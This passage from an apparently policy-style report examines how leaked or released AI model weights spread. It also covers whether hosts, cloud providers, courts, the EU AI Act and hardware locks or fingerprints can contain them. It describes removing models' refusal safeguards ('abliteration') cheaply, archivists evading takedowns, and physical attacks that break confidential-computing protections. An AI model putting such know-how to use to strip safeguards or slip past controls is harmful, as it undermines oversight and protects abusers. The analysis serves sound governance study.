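An earlier leak involved NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. In October 2022 its image model began circulating on 4chan and elsewhere, reportedly after someone broke into the company's code repositories. NovelAI had offered the model only as a hosted service, whereas Meta had sent its weights to thousands of outside researchers.

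Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, tried to get links to the files removed. In a takedown notice that GitHub published on 30 November, it complained about one repository and 23 forks (Anlatan, 2022). The repository linked to the leaked model and contained some of the company's server code. Anlatan said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its work. The repository's name suggests it offered a version for graphics cards with little memory, so within two months people were adapting the leaked model to ordinary computers as well as copying it.

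Anlatan also pursued links outside GitHub. In *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, a Hugging Face user called ryuuusyutumodelleaked questioned whether another model on the site was lawful and cited a copyright complaint that Anlatan had sent to Google on 12 November.

### A customer's copy of a Mistral model

Around 28 January 2024, someone calling themselves "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model impressed users and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Many suspected that it came from Mistral AI.

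Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the leak. He said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model in quantized and watermarked form, VentureBeat reported. The watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from, may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it did not prevent anyone from using the file. Another user had already converted the model back to a larger number format, which makes it easier to fine-tune but does not restore the precision lost in quantization.

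Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign of plans to take it down. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had made the model the previous year and already had better ones. It had also built the model from Llama 2, which Meta had given away.

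In a discussion called *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's Hugging Face page, one user defended keeping the file up as a statement about open access to knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested a similar motive, among others, for the LLaMA leak.

### Microsoft's attempt to recall WizardLM-2

In mid-April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia intentionally published the weights of WizardLM-2, a new language model, then deleted them from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board's approval before any model was published, according to a press report quoted by Slashdot.

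404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the hours before Microsoft withdrew it and uploaded it again. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had just put the model online when Microsoft withdrew it. It kept the model available under another name and published the results of its own toxicity test.

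Ten days later the team's older models seemed to have disappeared too. The GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) posted a list of copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and invited people to add others from their own hard disks. ethanc8 warned that nobody had checked whether the copies matched the originals. This is a drawback of deleting the official version, since people who download from a stranger may get a damaged or altered file.

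Microsoft acted much faster to recall WizardLM-2 than most rights holders do, and it controlled the accounts that had published the model. The recall still failed because people outside Microsoft's control had already downloaded copies from a public page. WizardLM-2 was also a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which Mistral had already published, so even a complete recall would have removed only what Microsoft's team had added.

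### Claude Code's source code

In spring 2026 Anthropic tried to contain a leak of ordinary software, the source code for Claude Code. This program lets the company's Claude models write and run code on a customer's computer. On 30 March Anthropic published an update that mistakenly included a debugging file. The file pointed to an archive of the program's complete source code on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A developer named Chaofan Shou noticed the leak and told others.

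The archive held nearly 2,000 files and revealed unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. It did not include Claude's weights, so people who copied the code still needed either hosted access to Claude or a different model to make it useful. Anthropic blamed human error rather than a security breach and said the leak had exposed no customer data.

Anthropic withdrew the update, but the code had spread to thousands of GitHub pages within hours, Trend Micro reported. GitHub at first disabled a whole network of about 8,100 repositories, as it had done with LLaMA's 403. Anthropic then partly retracted its notice, reducing the target to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Press reports of a takedown of more than 8,000 copies are therefore misleading, because many of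 those repositories probably contained nothing that Anthropic wanted to remove. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before the company withdrew the package, but a fork is not necessarily a copy of the leaked code either.

An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later removed the software and took the public code down. GitHub disabled 438 repositories in response to a notice from Anthropic (2025) dated 10 March 2025, which was probably prompted by that exposure.

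Deleting copies could not undo the commercial damage, because competitors who had read about the unreleased features still knew what Anthropic was planning. The Decoder described the code as a blueprint for replicating the product's abilities.

Competitors may also reproduce some of a model's abilities without copying its weights, by training another model on its answers. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract abilities from Claude.

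### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who had the file beforehand | How it got out | What the developer did | Copies reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | The company | Reportedly through a break-in | Sent copyright notices to GitHub and Google | Links on GitHub in late November 2022 |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Meta and as many as 4,000 outside researchers | Probably through an approved applicant, who posted a torrent | Disabled a download link and sent takedown notices | Several torrents, and uploads to hosting sites |
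| miqu, January 2024 | Mistral and a few early customers | A customer's employee posted it | Asked for attribution | The original upload, still online after Mistral's confirmation |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft | Its own researchers published it | Deleted it within hours | A list of mirrors on 26 April 2024 |
| Claude Code (source code), March 2026 | Anthropic | A packaging mistake | Withdrew the update and sent takedown notices | Thousands of GitHub pages within hours |

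The last column describes the first days and weeks after each file leaked. Some of those links have probably stopped working since, as old torrents do, and private copies leave no public trace. But in every case, outsiders had copies before the developer could respond, and the developer could then act only against the pages it knew about.

People wanted these files enough to copy and improve them in their free time, and they could run at least the smaller models on hardware they owned or could rent cheaply. They might put less work into a model that needed far more hardware, or one barely better than a model they could already download. No figures from the takedown campaigns show how many people looked for a file and gave up, so the notices may have stopped casual users more often than the surviving copies suggest.

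None of the four models is known to have been both among the best of its day and under strict security when it leaked. Meta had sent LLaMA to thousands of people, and Presser compared it with a model from 2020. Mistral called miqu an old model, Microsoft published WizardLM-2 itself, and NovelAI was a small company with a specialised product. In each case, somebody either wanted the public to have the file or published it by mistake. A spy who stole a company's best model would have good reason to keep quiet, so public leaks are a poor guide to how often thieves take weights.

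## Can hosting sites, cloud providers or courts contain a released model?

Once a model is public, its developer can no longer control the copies, but other companies and public authorities might still make it harder to find, run or use in business. Hosting sites can delete it, cloud providers can refuse customers, and courts and regulators can pursue anyone they can identify.

Hugging Face matters most among the hosts because so many people get their models there. Its rules ban sexual content created without the subject's consent. They also ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that tries to generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

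It is less clear how these rules apply to "abliterated" models. In 2024 researchers found that a small part of a language model can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part, or "abliterating" the model, makes it refuse far less often. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

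In early October Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same person still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models marketed for cyberattacks were also still available. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

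The policy bans models designed for attacks, but a model that never refuses has many uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought offering finished copies to everyone was different.

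Removing a model's safeguards is cheap for someone with the skills. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200. If Hugging Face deleted all the abliterated models, a skilled attacker could make another for a few hundred dollars and some time, while an unskilled one would have to find a copy elsewhere. Deleting just one of the thousands of models would hardly affect either attacker.

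Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, a service that lets people run models on its cloud, because it could check users' requests and the models' output. In June 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces by asking them to undress a computer-generated woman, and seven complied. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. This shows a failure to use an existing control, so it is weak evidence about whether hosts can contain files.

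### Civitai bans models of real people

The largest test of deletion by a host took place at Civitai, a site where people share image models. Most of the files there are LoRAs, small add-ons that adjust a larger model to produce a particular style, object or person.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures on the model's page were acceptable.

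Payment companies forced Civitai to restrict content showing real people. In April 2025 the site stopped people from earning money on such content and made it harder to find, as reported in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned all such content, however innocent. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

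404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would make non-consensual AI pornography significantly harder to produce, at least for a time. Another site, Tensor.Art, then announced temporary restrictions on pornographic models and AI models of celebrities, also because of payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, people who made these models were running out of easy places to post them.

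The best argument for enforcement at hosts is that it can target many sites at once. A few payment companies serve a great many websites, so they can pressure several at the same time. In Britain, blocking dozens of piracy sites together changed people's habits, although blocking one had not. But a payment company has little power over a site that doesn't charge its users.

### Where the deleted models went

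Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. That is consistent with the Oxford count, since people were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month by December 2024.

Civitai left the models available to their uploaders for a short time before deleting them. Users were already organising an archive on Discord, and some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there.

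The archivists had given the models names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users went to a separate index site, where they could look up a model by its old name, old link or cryptographic hash.

404 Media found about a tenth of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Others may have been on different sites or private disks. But the models had become much harder to find for someone who had just browsed Civitai.

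The archive was also vulnerable because its index listed files by hash. Hugging Face could probably have compared those hashes with its own files and deleted the matches. The archivists could have prevented this by altering each file slightly, but they would then have had to update their index. Hugging Face did not respond when 404 Media asked about its plans.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked for similar copying across eight hosts. They identified 23,947 image models advertised for uses that at least one major host prohibited or restricted. Most were for sexual images, but more than a third could copy someone else's characters or other material, so the total covers much more than abuse. It also counts copies of the same model separately, and about 41% of the entries were copies that one site had mirrored from another.

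More of these models appeared in April 2025 than in any other month. About 62% of that month's new entries were on one archive site, and 79% of those arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules and a month before it banned models of real people. The timing makes it likely that the new rules caused this, though Wang and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. Advance notice gives honest users time to save their work, but it also gives archivists time to copy the models.

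The archive kept many of its files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to just 424 accounts. Hugging Face could have removed a large part of the archive in a day by closing those accounts. The uploaders could have returned under new names, but they would have had to upload everything again, and some might not have bothered.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026, users of the board shared 98.7% of their openly sexual models through a single archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the models shared from this site at least once, but people could still download them. People go to an archive for models they can no longer get elsewhere, so the 63% figure doesn't measure the share of all deleted models that survive.

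Better tools have also made Civitai's ban less relevant. A LoRA of a particular person typically requires 20 or more photographs, but newer programs can animate a single photograph. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the sexual images and videos on the board depicted people who were not celebrities. Most of the videos were made with Wan, a general-purpose open-weight model that a host would have little reason to delete.

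The law has not yet been shown to reduce the total amount shared either. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened after Congress moved to criminalise sharing deepfake pornography and a leading site, MrDeepfakes, closed. They compared forum sections for deepfakes with sections for other pornography, and found that people shared and requested more deepfakes on other sites. Because the closure came a week after the bill's passage became almost certain, they could not separate the effects of the two events.

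Hosts contain a model better when they block it before anyone else can download it. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material, and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no Civitai models designed to make photorealistic images of children, and took this as evidence that active enforcement can work. The maker of a blocked model still has a copy, but can't distribute it through that host.

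Screening models by name alone would be crude. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search of Civitai and Hugging Face for words often used as code for abusive models returned more than 29,000 results in May 2026. One of the words was "realistic", which could also describe a harmless model, such as one for drawing trees.

Hugging Face seems to have relied heavily on outsiders to find the worst models, even though only the company can search every file it stores. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the company had removed some deepfake tools after earlier press investigations, but that many others remained.

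### Archives designed to outlast Hugging Face

In 2026 some people began building BitTorrent archives so that open models would survive if Hugging Face deleted them. One archive, Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, promises links that nobody can take down. It listed more than 669,000 eligible models with permissive licences, and it checks each file against the hash Hugging Face published, so users know they have the original.

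Many of its torrents were weaker than the slogan suggests. Eight of the nine models on its trending list had between one and nine seeders each, and the ninth showed no count, although the same page listed 760 to 1,800 seeders for three models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model on the trending list had only one seeder. If that seeder could upload 100 megabits a second, a single downloader would need about 17 hours to get the file, and the download would stall whenever the seeder went offline.

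Pirate Face also depended on Hugging Face. It accepted only models already hosted there, and its torrents could fetch the files from Hugging Face's servers. This makes downloads reliable while the files stay up, but it gives people little reason to store copies until a model disappears.

LibreAGI, a members-only archive, tries to keep rare files available by rewarding members who seed them. Members earn credits for seeding, at four times the normal rate if they hold the only live copy. In *LibreAGI*, Park (2026) found 33 entries in the archive's public catalogue at the end of November, totalling about 936 gigabytes. Of these entries, 23 were models with their refusals removed.

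Anyone can download the catalogue, and a new operator could use it to rebuild the same torrents. Closing the site would not destroy the members' copies or the means of reconnecting them. But on 1 December every original was still freely available on Hugging Face, so the archive had not yet been needed to replace a model that was no longer available there.

These archives will probably preserve popular models, but thousands of people have already saved those. Obscure models will depend on a few volunteers who have enough storage to keep copies.

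### How much memory a model needs

A person who has the weights still needs a machine that can run them. The parameters normally have to fit in fast memory, so the minimum memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. A trillion parameters at four bits (half a byte) each need about 500 gigabytes.

| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
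| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Actual file sizes are close to these figures. Pirate Face lists a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 56 gigabytes and a compressed version at 12. A running model also needs some memory for the text it is processing, and longer text needs more.

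A high-end gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run the compressed Qwen model at home without anyone's permission. A trillion-parameter model at four bits would need at least 21 cards with 24 gigabytes each, too many for most people to connect in practice. Eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each would be enough. Buying them costs as much as a house in many places, but in 2023 people could rent an A100 for about $2 an hour, so eight would cost less than $400 a day.

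Large models can also run on computers with less memory, but more slowly. Many of the largest are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. If each parameter is stored in four bits, the computer has to read 16 gigabytes for every token. A solid-state drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second takes about 2.3 seconds to do this, so a 1,000-word answer would take roughly 50 minutes.

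That would be useless for a chatbot but tolerable for someone who needs one answer. More memory fixes the problem. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, for around $10,000, which can barely hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model at four bits each.

Image and video models are also becoming easier to run on home hardware. Cui and colleagues report that a common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a popular version of the video model Wan needs 24, which many users still do not have. A guide that circulated on 4chan showed how to cut the time needed to generate a video on home hardware from 50 minutes to five.

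### What cloud providers could check

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes customer checks and monitoring by hosts and deployers as the main means of control left after a release. Companies that offer ready-to-run models know which ones their customers use. They can refuse to offer a model with its safeguards removed, filter requests and close accounts. They are also easy to find. Wang and colleagues identified two that together offered 3,930 of the image models in their study, so a rule addressed to those two firms could have ended that service for customers without a suitable computer of their own.

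General cloud providers see less of what their customers run, but they could still check who the customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. Running a downloaded model involves no training, so the reporting requirement would not have covered most misuse of open weights.

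Identity checks would catch people on sanctions lists, people paying with stolen cards, and banned customers who return under their own names. They would also leave records that investigators could use after an attack. But a front company with a bank account and a plausible website would probably pass them.

Looking for suspicious behaviour is harder, because renting eight chips for a day is ordinary. Suppose 100,000 customers do this and ten are dangerous. A test that flags 90% of the dangerous customers and 1% of the others would flag nine dangerous customers and about 1,000 innocent ones. A provider would have to investigate more than 100 customers for each dangerous one it found.

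Checking customers is more practical when the misuse is large. A group running a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model around the clock would spend $1,600 an hour at the same price. Few customers spend that much, so a provider can check what each one is doing. Cloud checks could therefore do more to limit the scale of misuse than to prevent a single use.

Cloud providers' checks on customers also depend on international agreement. If American providers screen their customers and providers elsewhere do not, a customer who wants to avoid screening will rent abroad. As compression and home hardware improve, people can also run more models at home, without a cloud provider.

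### Licences and the Llama case

Llama's licence and the policy attached to it prohibited military uses. Researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, nevertheless used a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Reuters reported on their paper in November 2024.

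Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI. Both statements may be true, but Meta could not remove the model from the researchers' computers, and an American judgment against a Chinese military academy would have been very hard to enforce. A few days later, Meta said it would allow US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

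The licence worked better on large companies. Llama 2's terms required any firm whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for a separate licence. Only a handful of companies are that big, and each has lawyers, American assets and a reason to avoid a dispute with Meta.

Terms can also get lost as people modify and re-upload a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to derived versions. In one small example, Park found that LibreAGI's catalogue listed four compressed models under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits nearly any use, although their original pages said the base model's own licence applied.

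Many leading open-weight models now have permissive licences, so their developers have no contractual ground to object when someone removes a model's refusals or sells the modified version.

### Does copyright protect weights?

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If an approved user breaks a licence by posting the weights, the developer can sue that user, but may have no contract with the thousands who download the file afterwards. Copyright would solve this problem because it applies to anyone who makes a copy, but courts have not settled whether it covers model weights.

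In the United States, copyright requires human creativity. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about telephone directories, that hard work alone is not enough. An automatic process, not a person, sets the individual numbers in a trained model by adjusting them to reduce the model's errors on its training data, so a court could decide that the file has no human author.

Developers can answer that people choose the data, design the model and steer its training. They can also point out that copyright still protects ordinary software after a compiler automatically turns its source code into machine code. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates what a programmer wrote, while training extracts patterns from an enormous amount of other people's work.

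The European Union has a separate right for databases that protects investment rather than creativity. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the right covers investment in finding and collecting existing data, not in creating new data. Weights look more like newly created data, so this right may not help either.

Trade-secret law fits a leaked closed-weight model better. A court can order someone who knowingly received a stolen secret to stop using it and destroy the file. But information that becomes generally known is no longer secret, so the developer has to act before copies spread widely. A developer that published the weights itself has no trade-secret claim over them.

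Takedown notices can work even when no court has decided whether the claimant holds a copyright. Meta's 2023 notices over LLaMA asserted copyright, and GitHub complied without such a ruling. An uploader who objects can make the claimant choose between suing and letting the file return. Under Hugging Face's procedure, as ConductAtlas describes it, the claimant has 14 US business days to go to court after hearing of a valid counter-notice. A developer unsure of its rights might let the file return rather than risk losing a case, which would weaken all its later notices.

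Even a clear ruling in favour of developers would mostly help them act against hosts and companies. People still share songs without permission, even though the record labels' copyright in them is undisputed.

Laws against particular tools could avoid the copyright question, because they would not depend on who owns the weights. Transformer reported in June 2026 that sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in Britain and the United States, but that neither country yet explicitly banned distributing tools for making them. Britain had passed such a ban, but it had not yet taken effect.

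### Bans on named models

Governments can also decide what their own staff and suppliers use. In February 2025 Australia told its federal departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from all government systems and devices. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Defense Department to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek and its parent company, and generally barred contractors from using it on the department's contracts.

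These bans are fairly easy to enforce. A department controls its own computers, and a supplier that lies about its software can lose the contract. Most suppliers will comply for the same reason that most companies buy software licences.

A ban that identifies a model by name or developer is less clear when the weights are open. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Whether a ban on DeepSeek models should cover R1 1776 depends on the ban's purpose. If officials worry that an app sends data to China, running the weights on a government server avoids the problem. If they fear hidden flaws in the model itself, renaming it and retraining it a little may not remove them.

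Procurement bans aim only to protect the government from a product, and they don't stop anyone else from downloading the model.

### What could a recall mean?

The European Commission has the most explicit power to act against a model after its release. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

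The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose these fines began in August 2026.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching the market, while recalling it means getting it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled.

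These terms make sense for a hosted model, which its provider can switch off, and for a machine with built-in AI that a hospital has bought. But returning a copy of downloaded weights achieves nothing if the user keeps another, and the developer usually cannot disable the file.

A recall of open weights would therefore have to combine several more limited steps. The developer could delete its download page and ask hosts to remove copies and derived versions. If it had required people to register, it could write to them. It could also publish a safer version and urge businesses to switch, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that such updates work only if users choose to install them.

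European businesses would probably take a recall seriously. A bank that had built a product on the recalled model would face questions from its regulator, insurer and customers, and could replace the model at some cost. A hobbyist might never hear of the recall. Microsoft wanted WizardLM-2 back, but its attempt to withdraw the model failed within hours. A developer acting reluctantly at the Commission's request is unlikely to do better.

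A Commission fine may also have little effect on the developer. It would matter to a company that sells services in Europe, but much less to a foreign laboratory without European revenue or to an anonymous group that has published a modified model.

### Who has to comply?

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion by a host | People who browse popular sites | People who have a copy or know an archive |
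| Pressure from payment companies | Hosts that need to take payments | Free archives and torrents |
| Cloud checks | Customers who need many chips or a ready-made service | People with suitable hardware, and some front companies |
| Licences and copyright claims | Companies with assets and a reputation | Anonymous users and foreign armed forces |
| Procurement bans | Government departments and their suppliers | Everyone else |
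| Article 93 | Developers with European business, and firms that build on their models | Private users and developers beyond the EU's reach |

A determined person can usually avoid these measures. Someone who downloads a 27-billion-parameter model from a torrent and runs it on a gaming computer never deals with a cloud provider, has no government contract and is unlikely to be sued. For a model of that size, enforcement after release reaches determined users only if they make a mistake or someone reports them.

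The largest models are different because most people must rent machines or spend a great deal of money to run one at a useful speed. Of these enforcers, only cloud providers can obstruct a determined user who already has the model file. They have the most control when a model is new and few people own the hardware to run it.

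## Can the restriction be built into the file or the hardware?

Hosts, courts and cloud providers can do little about a copy on someone's own computer, so engineers have looked for ways to make the copy less useful. They can encrypt a model's weights so that only certain chips can open them, mark each copy so that a leak can be traced, leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, or build chips that block some files from running. Film, music and game companies tried versions of most of these ideas long before AI developers did.

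### Weights that only approved chips can open

A developer could release a model's weights as an encrypted file. Anyone could copy the file, but running the model would require the key. The hard part is giving the key to a computer without also giving it to the computer's owner.

Most proposals rely on confidential computing, a set of features that keep data in a protected area of memory which even the machine's operating system and administrator cannot read. Nvidia has offered these features on its data-centre AI chips since the H100. A locked model would run roughly like this:

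1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and signs a certificate for it.
2. The customer loads the encrypted weights. The chip produces a signed report, or attestation, that identifies the chip and the software running on it.
3. The developer's server checks the report against the chip maker's certificate. If it approves both the chip and the software, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
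4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model. The customer gets the answers but never sees the weights.

The developer holds the key to the weights, the chip maker holds the key that signs certificates, and each chip holds its own secret. The customer must not have any of these. If thieves stole the chip maker's signing key, they could write a program to impersonate a genuine chip, and the developer's server would send it the key to the weights.

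The developer also has to keep the server running, or customers lose access to the model. The developer could let chips store the key and work offline, but then it could not cut off a customer who broke the rules.

In 2002, Biddle and colleagues wrote that tying a program to one machine requires a machine identity that nobody can fake and checking code that nobody can easily alter. They thought this was more manageable than protecting songs and films, whose players must also hide secrets. Even so, crackers had broken every software lock then in use.

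Model weights are more like a song than a program in this respect. They are data, and someone who reads them once can run them without the lock on any computer with enough memory. But anyone can record a song when it plays, whereas people can use a model for years without seeing its weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls encrypted weights and keys managed inside the chip conceptually promising but undemonstrated for the largest models.

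### When the attacker owns the machine

In autumn 2025, university researchers announced three attacks on confidential computing, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the computer and interfere with the connection between the processor and its memory. The researchers said the equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for each of the others.

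Together, the attacks exposed protected data and the keys that processors use to sign attestations. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection for AI chips, because that protection depends partly on the processor beside them.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a rented machine in a guarded building, where the main worry is a dishonest administrator or another customer, and anyone who opened a server might be caught on camera. But someone who owns the machine can work on it in private for months and ruin a few more for practice. A developer that sends encrypted weights to a customer's own building is relying on protection that the chip makers do not promise.

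Chip makers can strengthen memory encryption, but this reduces speed or capacity. They can also put memory in the same package as the processor, where it is harder to reach. Large AI chips already have their main memory there, though the ordinary processors that work with them usually do not.

One successful attack on a locked machine is enough to produce an unlocked file, so the risk of a leak grows with the number of locked machines, just as it grows with the number of people who have a copy. Hardware locks therefore make most sense for a few customers with something to lose. A hospital that wants to run a closed-weight model on its own premises, for example, could accept a lock, a contract and occasional inspections, and would have little reason to attack the hardware.

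Locking the weights also removes much of what attracts people to open-weight models. Researchers could not examine the weights, and users could modify the model only as far as the developer allowed. If a rival published a comparable model without a lock, many users would choose that one.

### Watermarks that a device must check

In the copy-protection schemes of the early 2000s, a music or video player would check each file for a hidden watermark and, if it found one, block playback or require a licence. An AI chip could in principle do the same with model weights.

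Biddle and colleagues thought such schemes would fail, first because a player that checks for watermarks does strictly less for its owner than one that doesn't, so people will buy the one that doesn't. Ordinary copy protection does not have this drawback, because a player that supports it can play protected files as well as pirated ones. The law would therefore have to force manufacturers to install watermark detectors. Senator Ernest Hollings proposed a law of this sort in 2002, but Congress did not pass it.

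They expected a legal order to fail for technical reasons:

- Simple changes to a file could remove every watermark they knew of, or make it unreadable. A detector that tried to allow for all possible changes would have too much to search.
- Most schemes put the same secret key in every detector. Once someone extracted it from one device, everyone could use it to remove the marks.
- Users could replace a detector that was a piece of software. They could not easily replace one built into hardware, but the manufacturer could not easily update it either, and Biddle and colleagues expected it to be useless within days.

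These objections apply at least as strongly to model weights. A mark that a chip must detect has to survive both ordinary quantization and deliberate attempts to remove it.

### Fingerprints that name the leaker

A fingerprint is a mark that differs in each copy and identifies the person who received it. (It is separate from the digital fingerprints, or hashes, that BitTorrent uses to check a file.) No device has to look for the mark. If the file turns up in public, the owner can read the mark to find out whose copy it was.

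Biddle and colleagues saw fewer technical problems with fingerprinting than with watermarking, since the owner can keep the method and the key secret. The secrecy also worries leakers, because they can't be sure they have erased a fingerprint. When watermark detectors are available to everyone, leakers can use one to test whether they have removed the mark.

Their main technical objection was collusion. Two people who compare their copies can see where the files differ, and averaging several copies can damage the mark. They also expected trouble in court, because detection is probabilistic and produces some false matches. Making an individual version for each customer costs more. They also saw no reasonable legal response if most people shared files despite the marks.

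A fingerprint in each copy of LLaMA might have let Meta identify the leaker without relying on a link left in the torrent by accident. The mark could have been tiny, since twelve bits are enough to give each of 4,000 researchers a different number. Storing 4,000 separate copies of all four models would have taken about 944 terabytes, but Meta could have added the mark as each person downloaded the file.

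Collusion would still be a problem. People could easily compare their copies to find where the marks differ, because the weights are otherwise identical. Mathematicians have designed codes that can identify at least one member of a small colluding group. These codes require much longer marks, but a model with billions of weights has plenty of room for them.

Some marks identify the model rather than the recipient. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained models to give a particular response to a secret prompt, and found that the response survived further training on ordinary data. A developer can send such a prompt to another company's hosted service to check whether it is running the developer's model, without seeing the weights.

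Other researchers want to mark a model's text. A hosted service can add a mark as it generates each answer, but someone with the weights can skip that step. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) instead trained the mark into the weights, which harmed text quality less than an earlier method did. They reported that the mark withstood paraphrasing and some fine-tuning.

None of this is secure against a determined opponent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that people can, with some effort, defeat methods for tracing a model's ancestry and for marking its weights, though both make anonymous misuse harder.

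Fingerprints mostly deter people with a reputation and a job to lose, such as the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model. That copy was watermarked, but the employee leaked it anyway and may not have known or cared about the mark. Fingerprints do little to deter a spy who steals someone else's copy, because the mark identifies the victim. If anyone can download the file from a public page without registering, the mark can't be linked to a person.

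### Leaving knowledge out of the model

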